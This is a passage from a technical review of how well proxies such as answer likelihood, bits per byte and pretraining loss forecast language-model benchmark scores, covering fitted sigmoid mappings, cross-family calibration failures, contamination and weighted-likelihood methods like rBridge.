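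Researchers have also used it for single problems. *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (2024) studies which worked examples to put in a prompt. A single pass or fail on one problem gives little information about the effect of adding an example, so the paper measures the perplexity of the reference solution and reports that it correlates with pass@1. The model and problem stay fixed in this comparison, but a worked example can also reveal the benchmark's coding style, which would lower the perplexity without helping the model solve the problem.

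The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, published in September 2026 by a team at Shanghai AI Lab, gives both measures for a new architecture and for Olmo 3 7B. The new model has 8.9 billion parameters and learns to predict both the next token and a representation of the next group of four tokens. Both models trained on the same data in two stages. The evaluators drew 32 programs per problem.

| Model | HumanEval, bits per byte | HumanEval pass rate | MBPP, bits per byte | MBPP pass rate |
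|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | 0.384 | 27.1% | 0.475 | 34.5% |
| NCP-ArchPreview, first stage | 0.364 | 31.4% | 0.473 | 35.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second stage | 0.362 | 49.3% | 0.443 | 49.0% |
| NCP-ArchPreview, second stage | 0.339 | 45.6% | 0.454 | 50.9% |

Likelihood and pass rate both improved from the first stage to the second within each architecture. After the first stage, the new model was better on both measures. After the second stage, it had a better likelihood but a lower pass rate on HumanEval, and a worse likelihood but a higher pass rate on MBPP.

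The models in the second and third rows are a real counterpart to models E and F. Their HumanEval likelihoods are almost identical, but their pass rates differ by 18 points. With 32 attempts at each of 164 problems, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.7 points for each model, so sampling noise can't explain the 18-point gap and probably can't explain the 3.7-point reversal after the second stage. Differences between training runs could still account for some of the reversal, since each row describes only one run.

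The report attributes the new model's weaker code scores to the second-stage data. Only about 10% of it is code, so a model can fit the whole mixture better while getting worse at code. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the likelihood of HumanEval's solutions improved while the pass rate got worse.

The same report contains a more favorable result. Its researchers trained three versions of the second stage with equal budgets and different data mixes. The version with the lowest final training loss had the worst benchmark scores, and the one with the highest loss had the best. The researchers then measured the versions' likelihoods on solutions written by another model, Qwen3.7-Plus:

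| Data mix | NLL per token on function-writing tasks | HumanEval pass rate | MBPP pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.733 | 45.6% | 50.9% |
| V2 | 0.750 | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| V3 | 0.760 | 40.0% | 46.6% |

Solution likelihood ranked all three models correctly, while training loss ranked them in reverse. A straight line from NLL to the HumanEval score has an $R^2$ of 0.999, though such a close fit is less impressive with only three points. Extending that line to the model before its second stage, which has an NLL of 0.934, predicts a score of about 4%, but the measured score was 31%. The evaluators used different settings for the earlier model, but those are unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points. The report presents the lines as descriptions and does not claim that they predict the scores of new model families.

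### Better programs with worse bits per byte

Zheng and colleagues drop bits per byte as a main measure for code models. They study *proxy compression*, a training method unrelated to proxy metrics. During training, the model receives about 90% of its samples in compressed form, either as ordinary tokens or as symbols from a small neural compressor, and 10% as raw bytes. At test time, it reads and writes only raw bytes. The method is meant to provide the efficiency of short sequences without depending on a tokenizer after training.

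The main experiment used about 270 gigabytes of Python code. The researchers trained models of five sizes on 100 billion symbols each, so all the models of one size used roughly the same compute. A symbol is a token, a byte or a compressed unit. One control group trained only on tokens and the other only on bytes. The pass rates below come from one greedy attempt per problem.

| Training input | HumanEval+, 0.5 billion parameters | HumanEval+, 14 billion | MBPP+, 0.5 billion | MBPP+, 14 billion |
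|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 17.7% | 29.3% | 29.4% | 48.1% |
| Bytes only | 15.9% | 24.4% | 25.9% | 42.1% |
| Neural compression and bytes | 13.4% | 29.9% | 22.0% | 49.2% |
| Tokens and bytes | 12.2% | 30.5% | 25.4% | 49.5% |

At 14 billion parameters, the mixed-input models clearly beat the byte-only model, but their lead over the token-only model is much less certain. On HumanEval+, the best mixed-input model solved 50 of the 164 problems, compared with 48 for the token-only model and 40 for the byte-only model. With ten attempts per problem, the scores were 48.1%, 44.2% and 35.3%, respectively.

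Yet the mixed-input models had worse bits per byte on both raw bytes and compressed text. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because these models are trained to relate the two forms to each other as well as to predict the next symbol. Models trained to predict several upcoming symbols at once also often wrote better programs but had worse bits per byte. The researchers describe both patterns without giving the sizes of the differences.

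This is weaker evidence against reference likelihood than it first appears. The researchers computed bits per byte on 40,000 held-out code samples (about 150 million bytes), not on the solutions to HumanEval or MBPP, so the results concern a model's loss on code in general. Comparisons between token and byte models are also biased. A token model can produce the same text through several token sequences, and the usual calculation counts only one of them, so it understates the text's probability.

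The finding about predicting several symbols is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both token and byte models. A comparison of architectures in the paper's appendix is also harder to dismiss. EvaByte, the architecture used throughout the study, had consistently lower bits per byte than a Llama-style design of similar size but only matched its pass rates. Input format can't be the cause, because both models worked on tokens. A mapping fitted to one architecture would therefore have given the wrong pass rates for the other.

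### Correlations across many models

Comparisons of public models have often found that code likelihood and code scores are closely related. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that models' perplexity on Python code tracked their HumanEval results well, and recommended perplexity as a way to estimate such scores with little compute. It also warned that Codex might have trained on the evaluation text, which would make its perplexity misleadingly low.

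*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks, measuring bits per character on fresh text from each domain, which for coding came from GitHub. In every domain, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95. A correlation this strong can still allow large errors, because the typical distance from the fitted line is about 31% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the typical distance is nearly five points.

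The relationship may also not be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested open code models on several programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship, which changes the scores a developer would extrapolate. On a logarithmic curve, lowering bits per character from 0.4 to 0.3 adds about 29% more to the score than lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4, while on a straight line both steps add the same amount. The researchers also gave each model a short round of extra training before testing it, so that unfamiliar answer formats would not distort the comparison. A developer can't assume that the same curve predicts the pass rate of a model without that training.

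Comparing programming languages instead of models gives a very different result. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other languages, found no strong correlation between Codex's perplexity in a language and its pass rate there. Perplexity was highest for JavaScript and TypeScript, where Codex did best. The comparison is imperfect because the perplexities came from the earlier 2022 study and probably belonged to an older version of Codex. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) also found, across 18 models, that code perplexity varies by programming language. It ranked the languages within each model because raw perplexities are not comparable between models. A mapping fitted to Python solutions therefore shouldn't be reused for JavaScript, though these results matter less to a forecaster who uses one language throughout.

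On harder problems, the correlation across models is much weaker. In their comparison of 18 reasoning models, Patel and colleagues also tried a weighted likelihood of worked solutions written by stronger models. Its rank correlation with scores on USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, was 0.39, only somewhat better than the correlation for loss on web text. This is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.47 with 18 models.

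## How the fitted mapping fails on new models

Forecasters fit a regression from proxy to score on existing models, then apply it to a model outside that data. A close fit to the existing models is poor evidence that the curve will be calibrated for the new one, as the OLMo ladder's ARC Challenge forecasts showed.

### How the curve amplifies errors in the proxy

Let $p$ be the large model's true proxy value, $\hat p$ the forecast of that value, $g$ the fitted curve and $S$ the true score. The error of the forecast has two parts:

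$$g(\hat p) - S = \underbrace{g(\hat p) - g(p)}_{\text{effect of the proxy error}} + \underbrace{g(p) - S}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

If the proxy error is small, the curve is nearly straight between $p$ and $\hat p$, so

$$g(\hat p) - g(p) \approx g'(p)\,(\hat p - p).$$

The error in the score is therefore roughly the slope of the curve times the error in the proxy. For a sigmoid that falls from 100% to zero as the NLL rises,

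$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(p - p_0)}}, \qquad |g'(p)| = k\,s\,(1 - s),$$

where $s = g(p)$ is the score as a fraction and $k$ is the steepness. With a steepness of 10 per nat, a proxy error of 0.05 nats has these effects:

| Score | Slope, points per 0.01 nats | Effect of a 0.05-nat error | Effect relative to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.4 points | 48% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 8.0 points | 40% |
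| 50% | 2.5 | 12.5 points | 25% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 8.0 points | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 2.4 points | 2.5% |

Developers tend to prefer benchmarks where they expect middling scores, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't separate the models. A proxy error also shifts the forecast by the most points on those benchmarks. At low scores the shift is small in points, but the forecast can still be badly wrong in relative terms. The straight-line approximation also misses some asymmetry there. On the exact curve, an error of 0.05 nats turns a true score of 5% into a forecast of 3.1% or 8.0%, depending on the direction of the error.

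Real mappings can be steeper than this. At the rate seen between the two stages of Olmo 3 7B's training, an error of 0.01 bits per byte corresponds to ten points on HumanEval. The mapping is also steep for long exact answers. If a model has a 50% chance of sampling a particular 20-token answer, an extra 0.05 nats of loss per token lowers that chance to 18%.

Amplification also means that forecasting scores takes more compute than forecasting losses. Gadre and colleagues forecast both for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. They had to use more compute to train the small models to predict its average benchmark error accurately than to predict its loss.

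The two parts of the error can cancel, as they did for the ladder's Social IQa forecast, so one accurate final prediction doesn't show that the mapping is calibrated. Forecasters can measure the calibration error separately by feeding the large model's true proxy value into the mapping.

### Too few scores to determine the curve

When all the small models score near zero on a generation task, their scores can't even determine which sigmoid to use. Give the curve an adjustable ceiling $a$. Far below that ceiling,

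$$g(p) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(p-p_0)}} \approx \left(a\,e^{k p_0}\right) e^{-kp}.$$

The data can determine the steepness $k$ and the product $a\,e^{kp_0}$, but not the ceiling and the midpoint separately. Doubling the ceiling while lowering the midpoint by $\ln 2 / k$ leaves the product unchanged. Here are two such curves, both with a steepness of 10 per nat:

| NLL per token (nats) | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 0.80 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 0.87 |
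|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.67% | 0.66% |
| 1.2 | 1.80% | 1.77% |
| 1.1 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 47% |

If a forecaster's best small model has an NLL of 1.1, telling the two curves apart at two standard errors would take roughly 40,000 attempts from that model. Yet for a model with an NLL of 0.6, one curve predicts a score of 88% and the other 47%. Fixing the ceiling at 100% removes the ambiguity, but faulty tests or a strict answer parser can keep the real ceiling lower. Even with a fixed ceiling, the forecast still assumes that the curve is symmetric about its midpoint, and the forecaster can't test that assumption with scores near zero.

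### Borrowing stronger models

The usual remedy is to fit the upper part of the curve to stronger models that already exist, as Meta did with Llama 2. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies this remedy to benchmarks with generated answers, including MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. The paper needed a curve from size to score for a reference family in order to measure a model's "capability density", which is the number of parameters the reference family would need to match the model's score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters.

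They trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The largest run took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Their proxy was the NLL of a worked answer, and since most of the datasets lack written reasoning, they had GPT-4o write it. The small models' losses were enough to fit a law that predicts loss from parameters and tokens. But most of these models scored no better than guessing, so the researchers fitted the sigmoid with the help of well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and their intermediate checkpoints, ranging from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters.

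As a test, they fitted the sigmoid only to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. They judged the predictions effective from a plot. This is encouraging for generation tasks, but the test included only two large models and covered only the second stage, since the predictions used those models' measured losses.

The remedy assumes that the borrowed models and the developer's own models share one mapping. Xiao and colleagues made a fairly mild version of this assumption. Their borrowed models used different training datasets but came from one family and had the same vocabulary as the small models. A developer who adds public models from several unrelated families makes a much stronger assumption.

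The fit may not reveal a violation. Suppose the borrowed family needs 0.05 nats less than the developer's family to reach any given score, again with a steepness of 10. Where the developer's family scores 1.0%, the borrowed family scores 1.6%, a difference too small to detect on 164 problems. Where the developer's family scores 50%, the borrowed family scores 62%. If the developer's models supply only the bottom of the curve and the borrowed models only the top, the two sets of points join smoothly and the forecast there is 12 points too high. Weak checkpoints from the borrowed family help because they provide scores at the same proxy values as the developer's models, but the evaluator needs many attempts per problem to measure such low scores.

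Calculating capability density uses the same curve in reverse, from score to loss and then to size. On the steep part of the curve, one point of score corresponds to 0.004 nats of loss, but at a score of 95% it corresponds to 0.021 nats, so estimates of effective size are unreliable for models near the maximum score. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months, but they warn that this rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

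### Training data, tokenizers and architecture

Changing the training data is the most common way to move a mapping, at least when the proxy is loss on general text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers of nine multiple-choice benchmarks. They used over 6,000 checkpoints and fitted curves of the form

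$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}},$$

where the two $E$ terms are the losses that no amount of training on that corpus would remove. They then changed one ingredient at a time. Switching the pretraining corpus shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the same corpus moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect once they measured loss in bits per byte. Replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference.

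This supports reusing a curve across architectures trained on the same data, but only for predicting the answers' likelihood. The study doesn't cover the step from likelihood to score. For code, that step did depend on architecture in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, where one design had lower bits per byte than another but only matched its pass rates.

Measuring the likelihood of the benchmark's own answers avoids having to infer it from likelihood on general text. But training data still affects how likely a model finds the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, and which of many correct programs it prefers. It is a separate question whether a forecaster can reuse a fitted curve on another dataset by adjusting a few constants.

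### Prompts, answer formats and contamination

Changing the answer format can change the score without affecting the proxy. Removing a wrong option from a multiple-choice question doesn't affect the likelihood of the right one. Model B in the earlier example gave the right option a probability of 0.04 and the best wrong option 0.05. Without that wrong option, the model would answer correctly with the same NLL. Going from five options to four also raises the chance score from 20% to 25%, so the bottom of the sigmoid rises too. For generated answers, changing the parser or the characters at the end of the prompt can similarly shift the score by tens of points.

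Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in the training data, can change the proxy, the score or both. Suppose a model passes 30% of a benchmark's problems, and solutions to a tenth of the problems then leak into its training data. If the leaked texts are the reference solutions, the model may pass all of those problems, raising its score to 37%. If its NLL on those solutions also falls from 0.5 to 0.05 nats per token, the average NLL falls by 0.045, and a sigmoid with a steepness of 10 forecasts a score of 40%, which is fairly close, but only by accident. If the leaked solutions are instead different correct programs from an online forum, the score can still rise to 37% while the NLL of the reference solutions barely changes.

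A contaminated model among the borrowed ones is worse, because it distorts the fitted curve used for every later forecast. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, since their tuning data may resemble the test problems. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because many developers now mix such data into pretraining.

### How many tasks scale predictably

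*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. It counted a task as predictable if its score followed a nearly straight line against pretraining loss after a simple transformation, such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, followed no trend, varied too much to show one, or stayed flat before rising abruptly.

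The count is a good reason not to assume that a new benchmark will scale predictably, but it isn't a failure rate for two-stage prediction from answer likelihood, because it is based on loss on general text. Lourie and colleagues count a task as irregular when performance stays flat and then rises, even though it may follow a regular sigmoid, because that shape is hard to extrapolate. The models were also small, so some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for them.

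The more troubling result concerns the choice of validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. They plotted the models' benchmark scores against loss on held-out C4 and against loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when scores were plotted against loss on C4. When scores were plotted against loss on code, the C4 models appeared much better, reaching higher scores at worse losses. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, RedPajama looked like the better training corpus against C4 loss, but C4 looked better against code loss.

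The models and their scores were the same in both plots. Imagine a C4 model and a RedPajama model that both score 40%. The C4 model has a loss of 2.8 on web text and 2.4 on code, and the RedPajama model has 2.9 and 1.5. The RedPajama model appears better when scores are plotted against web loss, because it reaches 40% at a higher loss. The C4 model appears better when they are plotted against code loss, for the same reason. The real reversal probably happened because RedPajama includes a good deal of code and C4 very little. Gadre and colleagues had seen a related problem and suggested fitting a separate curve for each training dataset. Their models trained on C4 had the lowest losses on C4 but did not necessarily make fewer errors on benchmarks.

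Even with the same training corpus and validation text, two research groups can get different trends. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and *DataDecide*, and three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*, whose version of the test has more answer choices. On BoolQ, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. MMLU scores improved in both studies, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed greatly. The two setups also differ in other ways, so the number of answer choices may not fully explain the CommonsenseQA result.

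### Gains that pretraining loss cannot register

Developers usually follow pretraining with further stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Evaluators measure pretraining loss before these stages begin, so it doesn't reflect the resulting gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

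Part of that objection is a comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so their losses can't be compared with each other.

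| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Measurement error is far too small to explain this gap, since Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.06 on the public version of the index, with an interval from 145.34 to 148.51. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so no mapping that assigns higher scores to lower losses can fit both. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

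A mapping can appear to fit well when the later training stages are similar, as with the newer models. 机器之心 reports the loss and score for seven of Anthropic's 2026 models, three of them unreleased. A straight line fitted to these seven rises by about 5.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss and passes within 2.6 points of each model. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, well outside the fitted range, the line gives a score of about 155, while the three Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. A curved relationship could explain part of that gap, but not the 10.5-point spread among three models with the same loss.

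The problem also appears in trends over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later training and reasoning models. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed that progress. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall several times faster, but the capability index did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's report on the analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.

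Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer at GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, the NLL per token would rise by about 0.028 even if the model predicted the code equally well. That is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Other harmless changes can break the link between loss and ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Kaplan gives more ordinary examples, such as adding a second training objective or changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki, who proposed the measure, lists progress outside pretraining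 among its weaknesses.

Measuring the likelihood of reference solutions after reinforcement learning probably wouldn't restore the old mapping. Reinforcement learning for code rewards any program that passes the tests, so it can shift probability from the reference solution to programs the model tends to write. The pass rate would then rise while the reference solution's likelihood fell. A safer approach is to apply the same later training to every model in the fit, although very small models may gain little from it.

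### Checking a mapping before using it

Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to verify a scaling law in their own setting, using plots and regression diagnostics. For a two-stage forecast, the check could go as follows:

1. Fix the benchmark version, prompt, parser, sampling temperature and later training stages, and use them for every model. A difference in any of these can look like a difference between families.
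2. Hold out the largest models by compute. Holding out random points only tests whether the curve can fill gaps between models it has already been fitted to. All checkpoints of one training run should stay on the same side of the split, because they are not independent. The ladder's 1,400 points per benchmark came from 16 runs.
3. Backtest over a realistic distance. If the planned model will use 100 times the compute of the largest small model, the test should also forecast across a factor of 100. Repeating it with different limits and targets shows whether the errors are stable. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used backtesting to compare six ways of forecasting how well models perform as autonomous agents.
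4. Record the proxy error, the score error given the true proxy, and the error of the whole forecast separately.
5. Compare the residuals by model family and data mixture, then leave out one whole family at a time and predict its scores from the others.
6. Report an interval that includes the differences between families as well as the uncertainty of the fitted constants.

A residual is the measured score minus the score the curve gives for the model's true proxy value. If residuals average +6 points in one family and −6 in another, the overall average is zero and the fit may look acceptable, but a model from a third family could easily be six points off. The Olmo 3 7B and NCP-ArchPreview models differed by 18 points in HumanEval pass rate at almost the same likelihood, so any smooth curve of moderate slope must miss at least one of them by about nine points.

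If the sources of error are roughly independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{score}}^2 \approx g'(p)^2\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{mapping}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2.$$

If a sigmoid with a steepness of 10 per nat forecasts a score of 50% on HumanEval, a standard error of 0.03 nats in the proxy adds 7.5 points of error. Suppose that models from new families typically fall five points from the curve. Making one attempt at each of the 164 problems adds at most 3.9 points. If these errors are independent, they combine in quadrature to 9.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 31% to 69%. Making 50 attempts per problem would barely narrow the interval, because the proxy is the largest source of error. For forecasts near zero or the ceiling, computing the proxy's interval first and passing its two ends through the curve is better, because it keeps the result between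 0 and 100%.

Backtests can also check the intervals, but this takes many cases. If a forecaster's "95%" intervals contained the true score only 80% of the time, there would still be a 33% chance that five backtests all succeeded. Most developers have trained only a few large models on comparable data, so they can detect a badly miscalibrated mapping more easily than they can confirm a good one.

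## Better reference texts and token-level proxies

Many of the failures described so far come from scoring one reference answer that may be very different from what a model would write. A forecaster can keep the two-stage structure but score a different text or compute something other than average NLL from the token probabilities.

The benchmark's own answers are still a common reference text. *The COUNT* (2026) uses the bits per byte of reference answers from 74 task configurations as its main benchmark measure. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) does the same for GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval.

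### Scoring a stronger model's reasoning

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, score small models on reasoning written by a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest available at the time. They call the method rBridge. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, who also scored reasoning by GPT-4o, they leave out the final answer and give some tokens more weight than others. The method works as follows:

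1. The frontier model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) solves each benchmark problem and returns its reasoning and its answer separately. The evaluator records the probability of each token it wrote and discards the answer.
2. The evaluator runs the small model over the reasoning and computes the NLL of each token.
3. The evaluator multiplies each NLL by a weight based on the frontier model's confidence in that token, then averages the results.

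For reasoning of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{rBridge} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} -\ln p_{\text{small}}(y_i)\cdot\frac{c_i - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}},$$

where $c_i$ is the frontier model's probability for token $i$, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest such values in the text. If the two models have different tokenizers, every letter takes the probability of the frontier token it belongs to, and $c_i$ is the average over the letters in the small model's token.

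Suppose the reasoning for the egg problem includes the words "So the total is 72", and each word is one token:

| Token | Frontier model's probability | Weight | Small model's probability | NLL (nats) | Weighted NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 |
| the | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| total | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| is | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
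| 72 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The plain average is 1.75 nats, and almost half of it comes from "So", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The weighted average is 0.67 nats, and more than two thirds of it comes from "72". The frontier model's confidence in "So" was low because it could easily have opened the sentence another way.

This is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of wording, but the frontier model's confidence in a token doesn't measure how important the token is. The model also assigns probabilities close to 1 to "is" and most punctuation. If it assigns low probabilities to the tokens in a difficult step, that step gets a low weight even though the solution depends on it.

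### Why unfamiliar text gives a noisy signal

Koh and colleagues argue that a small model's likelihoods are informative only on text that resembles its training data. Small models generalize poorly, so their NLL on unusual text can move up or down during training without reflecting any change in ability. On the benchmarks whose supplied answers had the highest NLL, a one-billion-parameter model's NLL was at least as noisy as its accuracy. Even a frontier model's solution can contain unusual text. For example, the labels released with one earlier method include "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct.", which rarely occur in pretraining data.

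Replacing the benchmarks' answers with GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the small model's average NLL across five benchmarks by 74.7%. Some of that drop is probably due to length, because ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA supply only a short correct option, while a paragraph of reasoning contains many words that are easy to predict from the preceding ones.

### Tests on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters

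In the main test, Koh and colleagues paired a one-billion-parameter model with a much larger one trained on the same data and compared them at 15 points, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion training tokens. They fitted a curve that predicts the large model's accuracy or pass rate from the small model's rBridge score at the same token count, then tested it on points left out of the fit. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's results from each of four proxies measured on the small model.

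| Benchmark | Small model's own score | NLL of the benchmark's answer | NLL of GPT-4o's reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.19 | 3.21 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| MATH500 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.29 | 7.06 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 1.62 | 12.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.99 | 5.48 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| HumanEval | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
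| Average | 3.71 | 5.17 | 1.46 | 1.38 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the benchmark's answers with GPT-4o's reasoning, which lowers the average error by 3.7 points. Adding the weights lowers it by another 0.07. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model are similar, with average errors of 3.28 points for the benchmark's answers, 1.54 for unweighted reasoning and 1.48 for rBridge.

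The gains are largest on the three multiple-choice tests, where the supplied answer contains no reasoning. GSM8K supplies worked solutions, but GPT-4o's reasoning still gives clearly lower errors, especially for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the error falls from 6.9 points to 1.7. On HumanEval, the new text makes almost no difference. For the larger model, the NLL of the benchmark's own program has a slightly lower error than rBridge, 1.42 points against 1.47, possibly because rBridge discards the final answer and so presumably scores GPT-4o's description of the solution rather than the program.

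A real forecast would probably have larger errors than these. Fitting the curve requires the large model's scores, so a developer would have to train the large model first. Most of the held-out points probably also lie between points used in the fit. Since both models improve as they train, even the number of training tokens might predict the scores fairly well. Koh and colleagues compare rBridge with six other metrics but not with the token count, so the test can't show how much information about reasoning rBridge adds.

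### Using the same curve on a second dataset

A more demanding test uses a curve fitted on one pretraining dataset to forecast the scores of models trained on another. Koh and colleagues fitted curves from a one-billion-parameter model to a seven-billion-parameter model on the original data. They then trained both sizes on a trillion tokens of a new mixture, which included Korean, Chinese and Japanese web text, and applied the curves without refitting.

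| Benchmark | Large model, original data | Large model, new data | rBridge forecast for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

rBridge's average error is 2.5 points, compared with 3.4 for the unweighted reasoning and 5.0 for a crude forecast that assumes the new data will give the same scores as the old. On MMLU Pro, the crude forecast is better than rBridge. On CommonsenseQA, rBridge's curve correctly predicts a drop but misses the score by 9.7 points.

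rBridge also correctly predicts which dataset gives the higher score on all five benchmarks. But this is one pair of datasets tested five times, and the difference on MATH500 is only four problems out of 500. The researchers left out HumanEval because their software for extracting programs gave the new model a pass rate of zero. Whether a curve for code pass rates transfers to new data therefore remains untested.

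### Eighty statistics from one pass

Patel and colleagues also run models over solutions written by stronger models, which they call experts, but compute many more statistics than NLL. At each token, they calculate ten metrics from the candidate model's probabilities:

- the NLL of the expert's token
- whether that token is among the model's top 1, 2, 3 or 5 predictions (four metrics)
- its rank, and one divided by its rank
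- the entropy of the model's distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens
- the gap between the highest probability and the probability of the expert's token
- the highest probability if it belongs to a different token, and zero otherwise

They average each metric over the solution in eight ways, which makes 80 statistics. With a metric $m_t$ and a weight $w_t$ at each of $T$ tokens, a statistic is

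$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,m_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}.$$

The weights can be equal, or they can depend on the expert token's probability, the entropy, how common the token is, or how close its NLL is to the typical value. Unlike rBridge, the method needs the expert's text but not its token probabilities, so the expert can be a person, or a model that developers can use only through an interface.

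The next table applies two of the statistics to the earlier sentence. The frequencies are invented shares of all tokens in the expert solutions.

| Token | Frequency | Rank in the candidate's predictions | Top 1? | Top 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 1.0% | 7 | no | no |
| the | 4.0% | 1 | yes | yes |
| total | 0.4% | 2 | no | yes |
| is | 2.0% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 72 | 0.1% | 3 | no | yes |

*Frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy* weights each token by its frequency. The four tokens in the top five have a combined frequency of 6.5%, out of 7.5% for all five tokens, so the result is 0.87. *Inverse-frequency-weighted top-1 accuracy* weights each token by one minus its frequency, which gives 0.39. If training moves "72" from third place to first, the top-1 statistic rises to 0.60 and the top-5 statistic doesn't change.

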